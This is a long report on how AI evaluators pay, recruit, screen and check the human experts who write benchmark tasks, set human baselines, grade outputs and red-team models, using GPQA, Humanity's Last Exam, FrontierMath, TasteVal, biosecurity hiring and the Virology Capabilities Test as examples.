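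When the author repeated METR's analysis without any estimated times, the overall trend barely changed. This is reassuring, but it may be partly because models at the time rarely succeeded at the longest tasks. Stronger models complete more of these tasks, so errors in the estimated task lengths now matter more.

An organiser can keep the useful part of METR's bounty, which is the higher price for harder tasks, and still avoid most of the conflict. The evaluator should choose the tester and pay them by the hour, and the tester should not know how the author's fee depends on the result. Broad price bands would also help. If every task between 8 and 16 hours earns the same fee, adding an hour usually doesn't increase what the author is paid.

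### Rewarding questions that only experts can answer

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, tied question writers' pay to whether experts in the subject agreed with their answers and whether skilled people from other fields failed to find them. Agreement among experts is evidence that the answer is right, and failure by outsiders is evidence that the question is hard.

The details of such a scheme matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented amounts, that a writer receives $20 for each question, $30 for each of two experts who agree with the answer, and $20 for each of three outsiders who get it wrong:

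| Question | Base | Experts agree | Outsiders fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and hard | $20 | $60 | $60 | $140 |
| Correct but easy | $20 | $60 | $0 | $80 |
| Wrong answer | $20 | $0 | $60 | $80 |

The writer earns as much for a question with a wrong answer as for a correct one that is too easy, because outsiders will not match the wrong answer. Paying the bonus for outsiders' failures only when both experts agree fixes this. The writer still earns $140 for a correct, hard question but only $20 for one with a wrong answer.

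A bonus that depends only on whether an expert's first answer matches the writer's can penalise the writer for the expert's mistake. In GPQA, experts disagreed with the writer on 35% of the questions. In a quarter of those cases, the expert later described a mistake of their own, which raises the agreement rate from 65% to 74%. Such a bonus would have wrongly penalised the writer on about 9% of all the questions. A writer who keeps losing bonuses like this may start to choose textbook questions that no expert could get wrong. Letting the writer and the expert discuss a disagreement before anyone decides on the bonus would avoid most of these errors.

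The outsiders who test the questions also need a reason to try. If they receive the same fee for any answer, they can guess within a minute, and the question will look harder than it is. Paying them extra for correct answers solves this, but it also sets their interests against the question writer's, so the organiser should keep outsiders and writers from learning each other's names.

### Prizes for questions that defeat models

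Prizes can attract ideas from many people whom an organiser could never hire individually. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, worked with Scale AI and used prizes to build Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of difficult academic questions. CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the resulting paper, and those with more accepted questions would appear higher in the author list.

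Scale AI says nearly 1,000 people contributed, but there were only 550 prizes, so more than 400 contributors must have received no money. Co-authorship was the only certain reward, and it is worth much more to a doctoral student than to an engineer in industry. It also rewards quantity, since each accepted question could move a contributor's name up the author list.

Scale AI adds that several leading models had to fail an exact-answer question before it could enter the review. This requirement favours questions whose writers have the wrong answer, even if every writer is honest. Models will almost never give the writer's wrong answer, so nearly all of these questions pass, while many sound questions are excluded because models answer them correctly.

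Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 100 of which have wrong answers, and that models never match a wrong answer:

| Sound questions that models solve | Sound questions left | Wrong questions left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 80% | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

The problem grows as models improve. A filter that was tolerable with 2024 models could leave mostly faulty questions with late-2026 models, unless the writers had also become much more careful.

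FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientists, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). It blamed the incentives behind the exam. The exam's organisers later found an error rate of 18%.

The prizes are probably only partly to blame. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer in full, according to The Decoder. An hour of expert review for each of the 550 prize-winning questions would have cost about $55,000 at $100 an hour, or 11% of the prize money. An organiser with a fixed budget should be willing to offer smaller prizes to pay for this review.

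Early job advertisements for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, reportedly offered $300–1,000 per problem, depending on quality, plus a base of $2,000 a month for full-time contributors. A full-time contributor who wrote six problems a month at $500 each would have earned $5,000, or about $31 an hour for a 160-hour month. Unlike per-problem fees alone, the base pay gives contributors some income when they spend weeks on an idea that fails.

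Epoch AI offered a much larger reward for Tier 4, its hardest set of problems. Mathematicians received $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve, according to Scientific American. Epoch AI also paid for travel to a weekend meeting and expected participants to bring a problem based on their own research. They could discuss it there with colleagues in nearby fields, a form of review that an online prize contest lacks.

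FrontierMath also had many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The update corrected 123 and removed 5 of the 300 problems in the easier tiers (43%), and corrected 12 and removed 7 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 (38%).

Tier 4 had slightly fewer errors than the other tiers, which suggests that large rewards for defeating a model were not the main cause of errors. However, 14% of its problems were removed, compared with under 2% in the other tiers. Tier 4 problems are harder to write and repair, and their authors worked under different conditions, so the comparison can't settle how much the payments mattered. It does show that problems need checking even when their authors are distinguished and highly paid.

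Epoch AI has since tried a different approach with its collection of unsolved research problems. Working mathematicians propose problems that matter in their field, and an editorial board of three mathematicians decides which are interesting enough. Problems are not selected for being difficult for AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, so contributors have no reason to write trick questions. They might still overstate the importance of a favourite problem, which the board can help guard against. Payments to mathematicians are the project's main cost, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, because both the problems and the programs that check solutions take a lot of work.

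### Prizes for baseliners

Prizes are riskier when the aim is to measure human performance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, held in March 2025 to establish a human baseline on FrontierMath, offered each participant $150 for four and a half hours of mathematics, with another $10,000 for the top performers. The guaranteed payment was about $33 an hour for the time spent on mathematics, or less than $19 an hour over the whole eight-hour event.

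With a hypothetical 40 participants, payments for the event would total $16,000. Paying everyone METR's base rate of $100 an hour for the competition itself would cost $18,000. The totals are similar, but in the contest most of the money goes to a few people. A participant who expects to win has a strong reason to keep working, while one who falls behind after an hour has almost none. The best scores will be a good guide to what strong mathematicians can do, but the average score may be too low.

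Contests for the highest score can also encourage risky strategies. If only the top score wins, a person in fifth place loses nothing by abandoning a safe approach for one that will probably fail. An organiser who wants a reliable average should pay a smaller amount for every problem solved, so that each participant can keep earning until the end.

### Matching the payment to the job

Bonuses need more caution in grading and red teaming than in baselining. Graders paid extra for agreeing with one another have a reason to guess the popular verdict instead of giving their own, and red teamers paid extra for every dangerous answer have a reason to describe ordinary answers as dangerous. Hourly pay avoids both problems, and the organiser can check for laziness by reviewing a sample of the work.

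In a trial that compares people with and without AI, the payment terms should be identical in every group. A completion payment helps keep people in the trial, but it should not be so large that they feel unable to leave.

| Job | Suggested payment | Main remaining risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | Fixed fee on acceptance, with a bonus after independent experts confirm the answer | Padded or faulty tasks | The evaluator chooses and pays the testers |
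| Baselines that measure time | Hourly pay up to a limit, with bonuses for success and speed | Early quitting | One task at a time, and bonuses based on a length set in advance |
| Baselines that measure scores | Fixed fee for the session, with a payment for each problem solved | Skipping the hardest problems | The same problems and time limit for everyone |
| Grading | Hourly pay, with a bonus for accuracy on hidden test items | Skimming | Test items that look like the rest |
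| Red teaming | Hourly or daily pay | Exaggerated or careless ratings | Another expert rates a sample of the conversations |
| Taking part in a trial | The same hourly pay in every group, with a modest completion payment | Slow work in one group | Screen recordings and equal time limits |
| Collecting unusual questions | Prizes, with a small fee for every accepted question | Wrong answers that defeat models | Paid review before any prize |

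## Finding experts and testing their skill

Kwa and colleagues attribute some baseliners' failures to insufficient expertise. An organiser can avoid many such failures by carefully defining the expertise a task requires and screening applicants for it.

### Deciding who counts as an expert

Which experts to hire depends on the claim the evaluation has to support. METR's time horizons describe people who are new to a project, so the project's maintainers would be the wrong people to hire. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model outperforms leading researchers has to recruit leading researchers, or at least people of comparable skill.

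Job titles are usually too broad to identify the experts needed, and even someone with the right specialism can fall out of date. In the pilot by Huang and colleagues, someone who had moved to a newer subject no longer knew the latest papers on their old one, and found claims about it much harder to check.

A useful definition of "expert" names recent work that the organiser can verify, such as having "designed and run fine-tuning experiments in the past two years". "Expert in machine learning" is too broad, because it covers tens of thousands of people with little in common. The organiser should write the definition before seeing any applications, because it is tempting to relax it when few people apply. If the organiser has to relax it to fill the places, the published result should use the relaxed definition.

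### Where to look

Organisers mostly find experts through five channels. The table is a rough guide, since speed and cost vary a lot with the field.

| Channel | Speed | Cost | Reach | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal networks | Days | Little money, much staff time | Dozens of people | Resemble the staff and may share their views on AI |
| University departments | Weeks | Low, especially for students | Narrow academic specialisms | Few people with practical experience |
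| Open job boards | Weeks | Cheap to advertise, expensive to screen | Anyone who reads the board | Depends on the board's readers |
| Research-participant platforms | Hours or days | Low | Large numbers, few rare specialists | People who take part in many studies |
| Talent marketplaces | Days, if suitable people have already joined | A large markup | Many professions and countries | People who need extra income |

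Personal networks are one of the best ways to find experts for a first pilot, because a colleague who has worked with a candidate for two years knows more about their ability than an interviewer could learn in an hour. However, friends of the staff may know what result the organisation expects, which could bias their work. This matters most for graders and red teamers, because their work consists of judgements.

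University departments are the best source of people with a narrow specialism. Huang and colleagues accepted only current PhD students, because they wanted people who knew the recent literature and had found students more attentive to detail than faculty. That preference makes sense for checking citations, but someone who has run a ward would be much better than a doctoral student in public health at judging whether a hospital could actually follow a model's treatment plan.

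An open job board can reach good people whom nobody on the staff knows. METR advertised its baselining job on the website of New Zealand's effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about risks from AI. Readers of that site may work harder than average because they care about the result, but they may also be unusual in other ways, such as how closely they follow AI. Advertising on an ordinary programming board as well would be sensible.

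Marketplaces are fast mainly because they have done part of the recruitment before an evaluator contacts them. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on Mercor's workers, follows a former journalist given the pseudonym Katya. After an interview with Mercor's AI, she waited several weeks for her first offer. When that project ended within days, Mercor offered her another on a Sunday evening, with an online induction 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

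People who can start work on a Sunday with 45 minutes' notice probably aren't very busy. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people in this work as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work. Many of them are good at what they do, but if an evaluator needs the best cardiologists or security researchers, those people have plenty of other work and are the least likely to have signed up.

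The safest approach is to recruit through at least two channels and record which one each person came from, since a single channel would hide differences between the groups. If people from the staff's own networks finish tasks in half the time that marketplace recruits need, the human baseline depends heavily on the mix, and readers should know that.

### Credentials, interviews and work samples

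METR evaluates applicants with a paid sample task instead of credentials. The task takes between 15 minutes and eight hours. METR also pays candidates for its own staff jobs to complete take-home tests and work trials of about two days.

Marketplaces usually begin with a résumé and an automated interview. Katya's interviewer, a male voice called Melvin, asked specific questions about her résumé. An automated interview costs almost nothing and can happen at any hour. But it measures how well people talk about their work, and a candidate could read out answers from an AI model on another screen. A résumé is better evidence if the organiser contacts former employers or reads the candidate's papers, though it shows what someone could do a few years ago.

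A work-sample test resembles the job, so it can identify able people who haven't worked for famous employers. It does not necessarily lead to a more varied group. Most of METR's baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities, even though METR didn't ask for this. Graduates of these universities may do better on the test, or they may be more likely to hear about the job.

The main disadvantage of paid tests is their price. At METR's base rate of $100 an hour, giving 60 applicants a four-hour test would cost $24,000. Giving all 60 a half-hour test and only the best 20 the four-hour one would cost $11,000. The short test will reject some people who work slowly but well, so it should check for basic knowledge and not speed, which the longer test can measure.

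The strictness of screening also affects the result. Suppose baseliners' times typically differ by a factor of 2.3, as in the earlier example, and the sample test has a correlation of 0.5 with speed on the real tasks. Rejecting the half of applicants who did worse on the test would then make the average baseliner about 1.4 times as fast. A task that would otherwise count as ten hours long would count as about seven, and the time horizons of AI models would shrink accordingly. An organiser who wants to describe ordinary professionals should therefore reject only people who can't do the work. However strict the screening, the published report should give the share of applicants who passed.

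Sample tasks should come from outside the evaluation, or the people who pass will have seen some of it. If good tasks are so scarce that the organiser has to use test attempts as baselines, the attempts of people who failed should count too, because keeping only those of people who passed would guarantee a high success rate.

### How TasteVal raised the human bar

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI models can plan machine-learning research as well as experts can. Each of its eight tasks gives a person or model a goal, such as training the best possible model on a given dataset. The person or model decides which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and reports the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip within 120 hours of clock time.

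The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert baseline needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. How impressive such a result is depends on the skill of the experts behind the baseline, and Jaffe and Sherburn made four choices that strengthened the baseline.

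**Directly relevant experience.** They recruited 24 people whose research was directly related to their tasks and who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. This guards against the drift that Huang and colleagues saw between neighbouring subfields, and people with recent research jobs are likely to know current methods.

**Paid reading.** Before starting, each person spent 4–16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review. They knew only roughly what problem they would face, so they could refresh their knowledge but not solve the task in advance. METR's baseliners had no such preparation, and in the recordings METR's staff watched, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. At the study's average pay of $119 an hour, this preparation would cost about $480–1,900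 per person, which is good value given that the median attempt took 67 hours of work.

**At least two people tried each task**, with an average of three per task (24 people across eight tasks). One person can have a bad week or choose an unpromising approach early on. Jaffe and Sherburn found large differences between people's results, so a baseline from a single expert could easily have been far too low.

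The baseline for models was the best human attempt at each task, not the average one. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above it. Each extra expert therefore raises the expected baseline, even if the new recruits are no better than the others.

For the models, by contrast, Jaffe and Sherburn averaged six runs per task. Opus 5.5's score of 2.3 therefore means its typical run beat the best of a small group of experts, which is a stronger result than beating the average expert. Comparing models with the best human attempt could mislead someone who wants to know when models first matched an ordinary researcher, because that would have happened earlier. The best attempt also partly reflects luck. An organiser can avoid this choice by publishing both the best and the average human score.

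The experts' one remaining disadvantage was the unfamiliar setup. An automatic monitor rejected experiment plans that were too vague or that told the coding agent how to write its code. It rejected about 12% of the experiments proposed in the best human attempts, compared with 2% for Opus 5.5. People's rejection rate was 69% lower in their last ten hours of computing than in their first ten. Rejected plans used no computing time, so the effect on scores was probably small, but a practice session would have saved the experts some frustration.

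The average human attempt cost $9,123, including computing, so 24 attempts cost about $219,000. Stopping at two people per task would have saved about $73,000. Few evaluators can afford a baseline like this for every task, but most could copy the paid reading, which costs little compared with the attempt.

### Matching people to tasks and checking their work

Most organisers write the tasks and then look for people who can do them, but Huang and colleagues started with the experts. Each expert proposed six research questions in an area where they had published, AI systems wrote reports on them, and the expert chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. This nearly guarantees a good match between expert and task. However, we can learn little from the results about subjects on which no expert volunteered, and the chosen reports may have been easier to check than the others.

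When the tasks are fixed, the organiser can show candidates a one-paragraph description of each and ask how recently they did something similar. People need to be able to decline a task without losing their place on the project, or they will accept work they can't do well.

Training should explain the rules and scoring without teaching people the answers. Huang and colleagues gave their experts a short exercise on general topics so that everyone would understand labels such as "inconclusive" the same way. Commercial projects often prepare their contractors less well. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among American data workers' complaints. Both problems also affect the evaluator, because graders who don't know how the organiser will judge them have to guess what it wants.

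Huang and colleagues checked the work itself by mixing claims with known answers into the ones that experts assessed. These hidden tests made up a quarter of all the claims, and experts received full pay only if they did well enough on them. The experts knew that there were hidden tests but not which claims they were. The researchers made most of the test claims by inserting realistic mistakes, such as reversing cause and effect, into true sentences from the reports. Inserting a mistake is much easier than finding out whether an unfamiliar claim is true.

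The pass mark needs care when the work is hard. If experts had to get eight out of ten hidden claims right, someone with the 60.8% accuracy of the study's unaided experts would pass only 18% of the time, so most honest people would lose pay. An annotator who marked every claim as unsupported without reading it might do better, because four out of five hidden claims were unsupported and that annotator could get 80% right. An organiser can prevent this by requiring a minimum score on the true claims and the false claims separately, and can set the minimum after a few trusted people have tried the claims.

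A second expert's opinion is worth paying for only if that expert knows the subject as well as the first and works without seeing the first verdict. In the pilot, second annotators with a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first annotator, which raised agreement without improving accuracy.

The pilot's annotators also got tired, concentrating well on the first few claims but less well as the session went on. In response, Huang and colleagues selected the most important and error-prone claims and let people save their work and return later. Spreading the hidden items evenly through a long session would show when each person's accuracy starts to fall.

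### False identities and the wrong expertise

A remote contractor may not be the person on the résumé. A qualified friend may take the interview, or an approved contractor may pass the work to somebody cheaper. The clearest sign is a sudden drop in quality between the screening test and the paid work. Other signs are a payment account in another name and a contractor who always has a reason not to turn on the camera.

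Mercor made Katya accept a background check and install monitoring software before she could start. A background check confirms that a person with that name and history exists, but it can't show who is doing the work a month later. A better test is an unannounced 15-minute video call in which the contractor explains a decision in work they just submitted. At $100 an hour, the call costs $25, and it also identifies people who had an AI model do the work and never read it. Work involving dangerous pathogens requires much stricter vetting.

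Experts have reason to be suspicious too. Katya first closed the page because an unknown company asking her to turn on her camera for an AI interviewer looked like a scam to her, and METR's jobs page includes a warning about recruitment fraud. Busy specialists are probably the quickest to delete an invitation that looks like a scam. An invitation should get more replies if it comes from a named staff member at the organisation's own email address and links to earlier published work.

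In a well-run project, experts from the wrong subfield are more common than frauds, and harder to spot because they are honest and well qualified. They take longer than others, spend much of their time on background reading, and get the general picture right but make mistakes on details. The easiest way to identify the problem is to ask people after each task how familiar the subject was, without letting the answer affect their pay. The organiser can then analyse the results with and without the unfamiliar tasks.

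### Contractors who secretly use AI

The harm a contractor does by secretly using AI depends on the job. A baseliner who uses AI finishes sooner, so the task looks shorter and the models look less capable than they are. A grader who pastes answers into a model may return that model's preferences as an expert's opinion, possibly in an evaluation of the same model. A task writer who uses AI may produce problems that resemble models' training data.

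There is good evidence that paid contractors use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors who worked on OpenAI's models were fired for it. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) adds that agencies with more than 10,000 contractors between them audit people for such shortcuts. The dismissals, which involved training work, show that employers catch some people, but they are a poor guide to how common the problem is.

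Estimates of how often workers cheat with language models come mostly from lower-paid online work. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) cites 2023 research finding that up to 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat on summarising tasks. The share may be lower among well-paid experts, who have more to lose. But models can now do many expert tasks that they would have failed in 2023.

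Researchers often fail to notice when workers submit answers written by language models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online, and 44 had seen answers that came from language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. Experienced researchers have run more studies, which could explain part of the difference, but they may also be better at recognising the signs. Of the 44, nine knew because workers had told them, and only five had used detection software.

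AI-detection software is risky when someone's pay depends on it. Suppose 10 of 100 contractors use AI, and the software catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the honest contractors. It would flag 12 or 13 people, more than a third of them innocent. A flag is a good reason to look at a recording or arrange a call, but it shouldn't be enough to refuse payment.

METR caught some baseliners using forbidden AI tools through screen recordings or other checks. Reviewers don't need to watch every recording. If a contractor visibly uses AI in five of ten sessions, three sessions chosen at random have a 92% chance of including at least one of the five. However, a screen recording won't show someone using AI on a phone. For a short, important baseline, the organiser can have people work in a supervised room or add a second camera, though both will put off some good candidates.

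*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) used lighter checks for people who labelled social media posts:

- The instructions explicitly banned AI.
- The website blocked known AI agents that can operate a browser.
- The software flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of a post.
- Three posts in every 30 told participants which label to choose, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the three.

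These measures stop careless cheating and cost very little. A determined person could retype the text or photograph the screen, and a modern model would easily handle posts that state the right label. Of the researchers surveyed, 32.3% had disabled copying and pasting and 19.4% had added CAPTCHA tests, both of which make cheating less convenient without preventing it.

Reducing the temptation to cheat may work better than adding more surveillance. People have less reason to cheat if they are paid the same for an honest failure as for a success and know exactly which tools they may use. Organisers should specify whether the AI ban covers AI summaries in search engines and automatic completion in code editors, because many people no longer think of these as AI. They should also ask about AI use after each task and promise full pay for an honest answer, since losing one attempt does much less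 harm than publishing a false baseline.

### Whether experts can still work unaided

Even an honest contractor may no longer be able to provide the baseline the evaluator wants. *Cyborg evals* argues that timing software engineers without AI is now mostly impossible because almost all of them depend on it. In its hypothetical example, a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 would take them 20 today. A model that could do such tasks would then appear to have a time horizon 2.5 times as long, which equals nearly six months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

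The error would be worse if it affected only some of the tasks. METR measured human completion times for its shorter tasks when engineers relied on AI less, and evaluators now need new times mainly for long tasks. If only the times for long tasks are overestimated, the strongest models' results are inflated most, and progress seems faster than it is.

Evidence that experts are losing their skills is still limited. Scientific American reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a US survey worried about this, but their worry doesn't show that it is happening. The article also describes an experiment in which programmers used a software library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz, with the largest gap on questions about finding and fixing faults. This shows that people learn less when AI does the work, but not that experienced engineers forget what they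 already know.

The problem will probably grow as the workforce changes. An engineer with five years' experience in late 2026, about the average for METR's original baseliners, started work roughly one year before ChatGPT's release. By 2028, an engineer with the same experience will have started after its release. Many engineers also refuse to take part in studies that forbid AI, according to O'Reilly's summary of METR's research, so those who agree may be unusual.

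A partial ban on AI can still work for some expert tasks, so "mostly impossible" is too strong as a general claim. Jaffe and Sherburn banned their experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, and got 24 complete attempts. This was possible because everyone had the same AI agent to write the code, so people who no longer program without help were not at a disadvantage. The ban covered only the judgement that the study was meant to measure. The same division would work in other fields. For example, a physician could use AI to write up a case but make the diagnosis alone. The division doesn't help when the skill being tested is programming itself, and over 67 hours of work a ban depends partly on trust.

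An organiser who needs baseliners to program without AI can measure how much slower they are than those in 2024 by first giving them ten older tasks with good human times from that year. If they take 1.5 times as long, dividing their times on new tasks by 1.5 puts the old and new measurements on roughly the same scale, whether they are slower because they depend on AI or because they are less skilled. Having three people attempt each of ten two-hour tasks would cost about $6,000 at $100 an hour. The correction assumes that the slowdown is the same on short and long tasks, so a few of the ten should be as long as the organiser can afford.

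*Cyborg evals* proposes replacing unaided participants with a comparison between people who use the current generation of AI and people who use the next. This matches how engineers now work and makes recruitment much easier. It measures how much a new model adds to what people could already do, which is useful for predicting its effect on the economy or on a would-be attacker. But the baseline changes with every release, so the results can't replace a fixed human baseline for tracking progress over several years. Evaluators who want both kinds of comparison should keep their old unaided measurements and record the exact model and version that each new participant used.

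## Hiring biosecurity experts

Biosecurity experts work to prevent accidents and attacks involving dangerous microbes and toxins. Evaluators hire them for much the same jobs as other specialists, but have to be more careful about who sees the material and what those people do with it. The resulting restrictions exclude many qualified people, and offering higher pay recruits few of them.

Most of the work is reading and writing. For micro1's *Biosecurity & Synthetic Biology Expert* role, contractors sort the ways people could misuse biology into categories, rate how serious each would be, and design safe scenarios for testing a model's safeguards. They also review draft benchmarks for dangerous cases the tests would miss. A generalist would struggle with that review, because noticing that a question is missing is much harder than checking the existing ones.

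Graders check whether a model helps with dangerous requests and whether it refuses harmless ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tests for both. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI's model handled 99% of safe prompts correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. Those percentages depend on experts classifying each prompt correctly, which is difficult for dual-use research, meaning work that could help both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker.

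### Advertised rates in 2026

micro1, which recruits specialists for AI developers, offers $50–90 an hour. It prefers at least five years' experience, and 8–20 years for senior contributors. Mercor's *Biology Expert (PhD)*, a role in AI safety, paid $65–70 and was open to people who had not yet finished their doctorates. Mercor has since closed it and now sends applicants to its standing pool of biologists, where past rates have been $70–105.

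Some listings on other sites probably advertise the same projects as Mercor's. OpenTrain's *Biology AI Safety Expert, PhD Required* (2026) has the same rate and nearly the same duties as Mercor's safety role. Weekday AI's *Biosecurity Research Specialist (PhD)* (2026), which recruits for an unnamed client, matches the $105 rate and the citizenship and location rules of a Mercor role for molecular biologists. If so, counting the four listings as separate projects would overestimate demand.

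At the lower end, Prolific's *Biology* listing says researchers tend to pay up to $60 an hour, and applicants take only a 10–15 minute test.

| Role | Hourly rate | Posted | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity specialist, micro1 | $50–90 | 2026, no exact date | Five or more years' experience preferred |
| AI safety biologist, Mercor | $65–70 | 2026, now closed | Doctorate finished or in progress; US only |
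| Biologist in standing pool, Mercor | $70–105 (past rates) | 2026, still open | Graduate degree and research experience |
| AI safety biologist, OpenTrain | $65–70 | 10 July 2026 | Doctorate finished or in progress; US only |
| Biosecurity researcher, Weekday AI | $105 | 5 May 2026 | Doctorate; US person in a Five Eyes country |
| Biology expert, Prolific | up to $60 | No date | Short screening test |

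Software specialists can usually earn more. Mercor's standing range for software engineers is $70–150, and METR offered its baseliners $100 before bonuses. Mercor also offered software and data specialists at least $90, the top of micro1's range, to write benchmark tasks, and required only three years' experience.

### Why scarce knowledge doesn't always earn more

Biosecurity experts earn less than software engineers for this work mainly because most biologists have worse-paid alternatives. The middle of micro1's pay range is $70 an hour, about 1.65 times the median microbiologist's wage of $42.30. For software engineers on Mercor, the ratio was 1.68. Evaluators pay both groups about the same premium over the median wage in their field, although far fewer people know how to handle a dangerous virus than how to write software. The premium is probably smaller for senior people, who earn well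 above the median.

Biosecurity experts also have little bargaining power because they have few clients to choose from. Almost every large company employs programmers, but only some AI developers, evaluators and governments pay for advice on whether a model could help someone misuse biology.

Some people accept low pay because they think the work is important. An effective altruism opportunities board lists ActiveFence's *Freelancer, Virology Expert, GenAI Prompts Review*, a job writing and reviewing virology prompts. The listing mentions direct impact and skill-building but gives no pay rate.

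Working on a sensitive subject does not seem to raise pay by itself. Five days after posting the safety role at $65–70, OpenTrain posted ordinary biology work at $80–90 for people with doctorates anywhere in the world. Another of its roles paid $70 and was open to applicants in Bangladesh and Brazil, so restricting the safety role to the United States did not visibly raise its pay either.

The $105 role pays at least 50% more than the safety roles, perhaps because its citizenship and location rules narrow the pool of candidates. But if Weekday AI and Mercor were recruiting for the same project, a single client set that rate and may just have had a larger budget.

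### What limits the supply

Hands-on experience is the hardest qualification to find. Many biologists can explain a laboratory method from a textbook, but someone who has used it for years will know which step usually fails and what the failure looks like. That knowledge goes out of date, and Mercor wants biologists who ran their own experiments recently enough to explain their decisions. People who have moved into management or policy may have impressive titles but little current laboratory experience.

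Biosecurity experts usually already have an employer. Many universities let academic staff spend about one day a week on outside work and require them to ask first. Mercor's safety role called for 15–25 hours a week and OpenTrain's for at least 20, so a professor with eight hours to spare could not take either. Doctoral students may find the time more easily, but they have less experience.

Government scientists face stricter rules. Those who work on biological defence often need official permission to take a second job, and they can't use non-public information from their post. Former officials have more freedom, but anyone who held a security clearance must still keep classified information secret and may need a government review before publishing.

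Citizenship and location rules exclude many of the remaining candidates. Under Weekday AI's conditions, a British virologist in London is ineligible because they are not a US person, and an American in Berlin is ineligible because Germany is outside the Five Eyes alliance. The likely reason is export-control law, under which showing certain technical information to a foreign national can count as exporting it. Candidates who meet these rules still need vetting, because citizenship does not show whether a person is trustworthy.

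Confidentiality can limit both what experts publish and what they contribute. Contractors usually can't publish their work, which is a drawback for academics whose careers depend on publications. Evaluators also want unpublished know-how, which experts may have learned from an employer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for which scientists wrote up laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that are not available online. Mercor and Weekday AI both forbid contractors from sharing an employer's confidential information, so a scientist who developed a procedure at a company may be unable to contribute it, even if it is harmless.

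Experts may also worry about being linked to harmful material, such as a document about weapons that names them or an AI account full of alarming questions. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more when it flags a user as potentially high-risk. An expert who tests the model from a personal account could therefore lose ordinary help and get unusually cautious answers that would spoil the test. The organiser should provide authorised accounts.

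These limits multiply. Suppose 400 people have the experience that a project needs:

| Condition | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship and location | 60% | 240 |
| Employer's permission | 50% | 120 |
| Enough free hours each week | 40% | 48 |
| Willing to accept the pay, secrecy and subject | 50% | 24 |

If three quarters of the last group agreed at a higher rate instead of half, the organiser would gain 12 people. Reducing the weekly hours so that 80% had enough time would gain 24 and cost nothing in wages. These shares are invented, but an organiser would do well to make the same comparison with real ones before raising the rate.

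### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known attempt to measure expert knowledge in this field. Virologists with doctorates and some doctoral students wrote its 322 questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, sometimes with an image, and lists 4–10 statements about it. To get a question right, a person or model must select all the true statements and none of the false ones.

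The organisers recruited 36 virologists for the human baseline. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, experts had 15–30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. They scored 22.1% on average.

This low baseline is compatible with experts being right about most individual points, because they must judge all six statements in a question correctly to get credit for it. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, will get all six right only about 22% of the time. The images don't explain the low score, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert average of 21.1% on the questions without images.

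Anthropic and OpenAI derive different standards from the same 36 experts. Anthropic compares its models with the experts' average score, while OpenAI uses 31%, an estimate of what the 80th-percentile expert would score. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%, well above both. A score of 25% would be notable by Anthropic's standard but not by OpenAI's, so anyone claiming that a model "beats experts" should specify which experts in the group it beats.

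Novices in the computer-based study also beat the baseline when they used AI models, averaging 27.7% on these questions, compared with 5.1% without AI. Most participants who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no performance bonus. That gave them little reason to cheat when they had to work without AI, but also little reason to persist with very hard questions.

OpenAI's account of the test does not include the virologists' pay. The best available estimate of the whole project's cost is $0.4 million, or about $1,240 per question. It comes from a METR (2026) article by a researcher who also worked on the Active Site laboratory trial. If three experts had each spent half an hour on every question at $105 an hour, their time would have cost about $51,000, or 13% of the total. Most of the money probably went on writing, reviewing and staff time, so paying baseliners generously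 would have added little to the cost.

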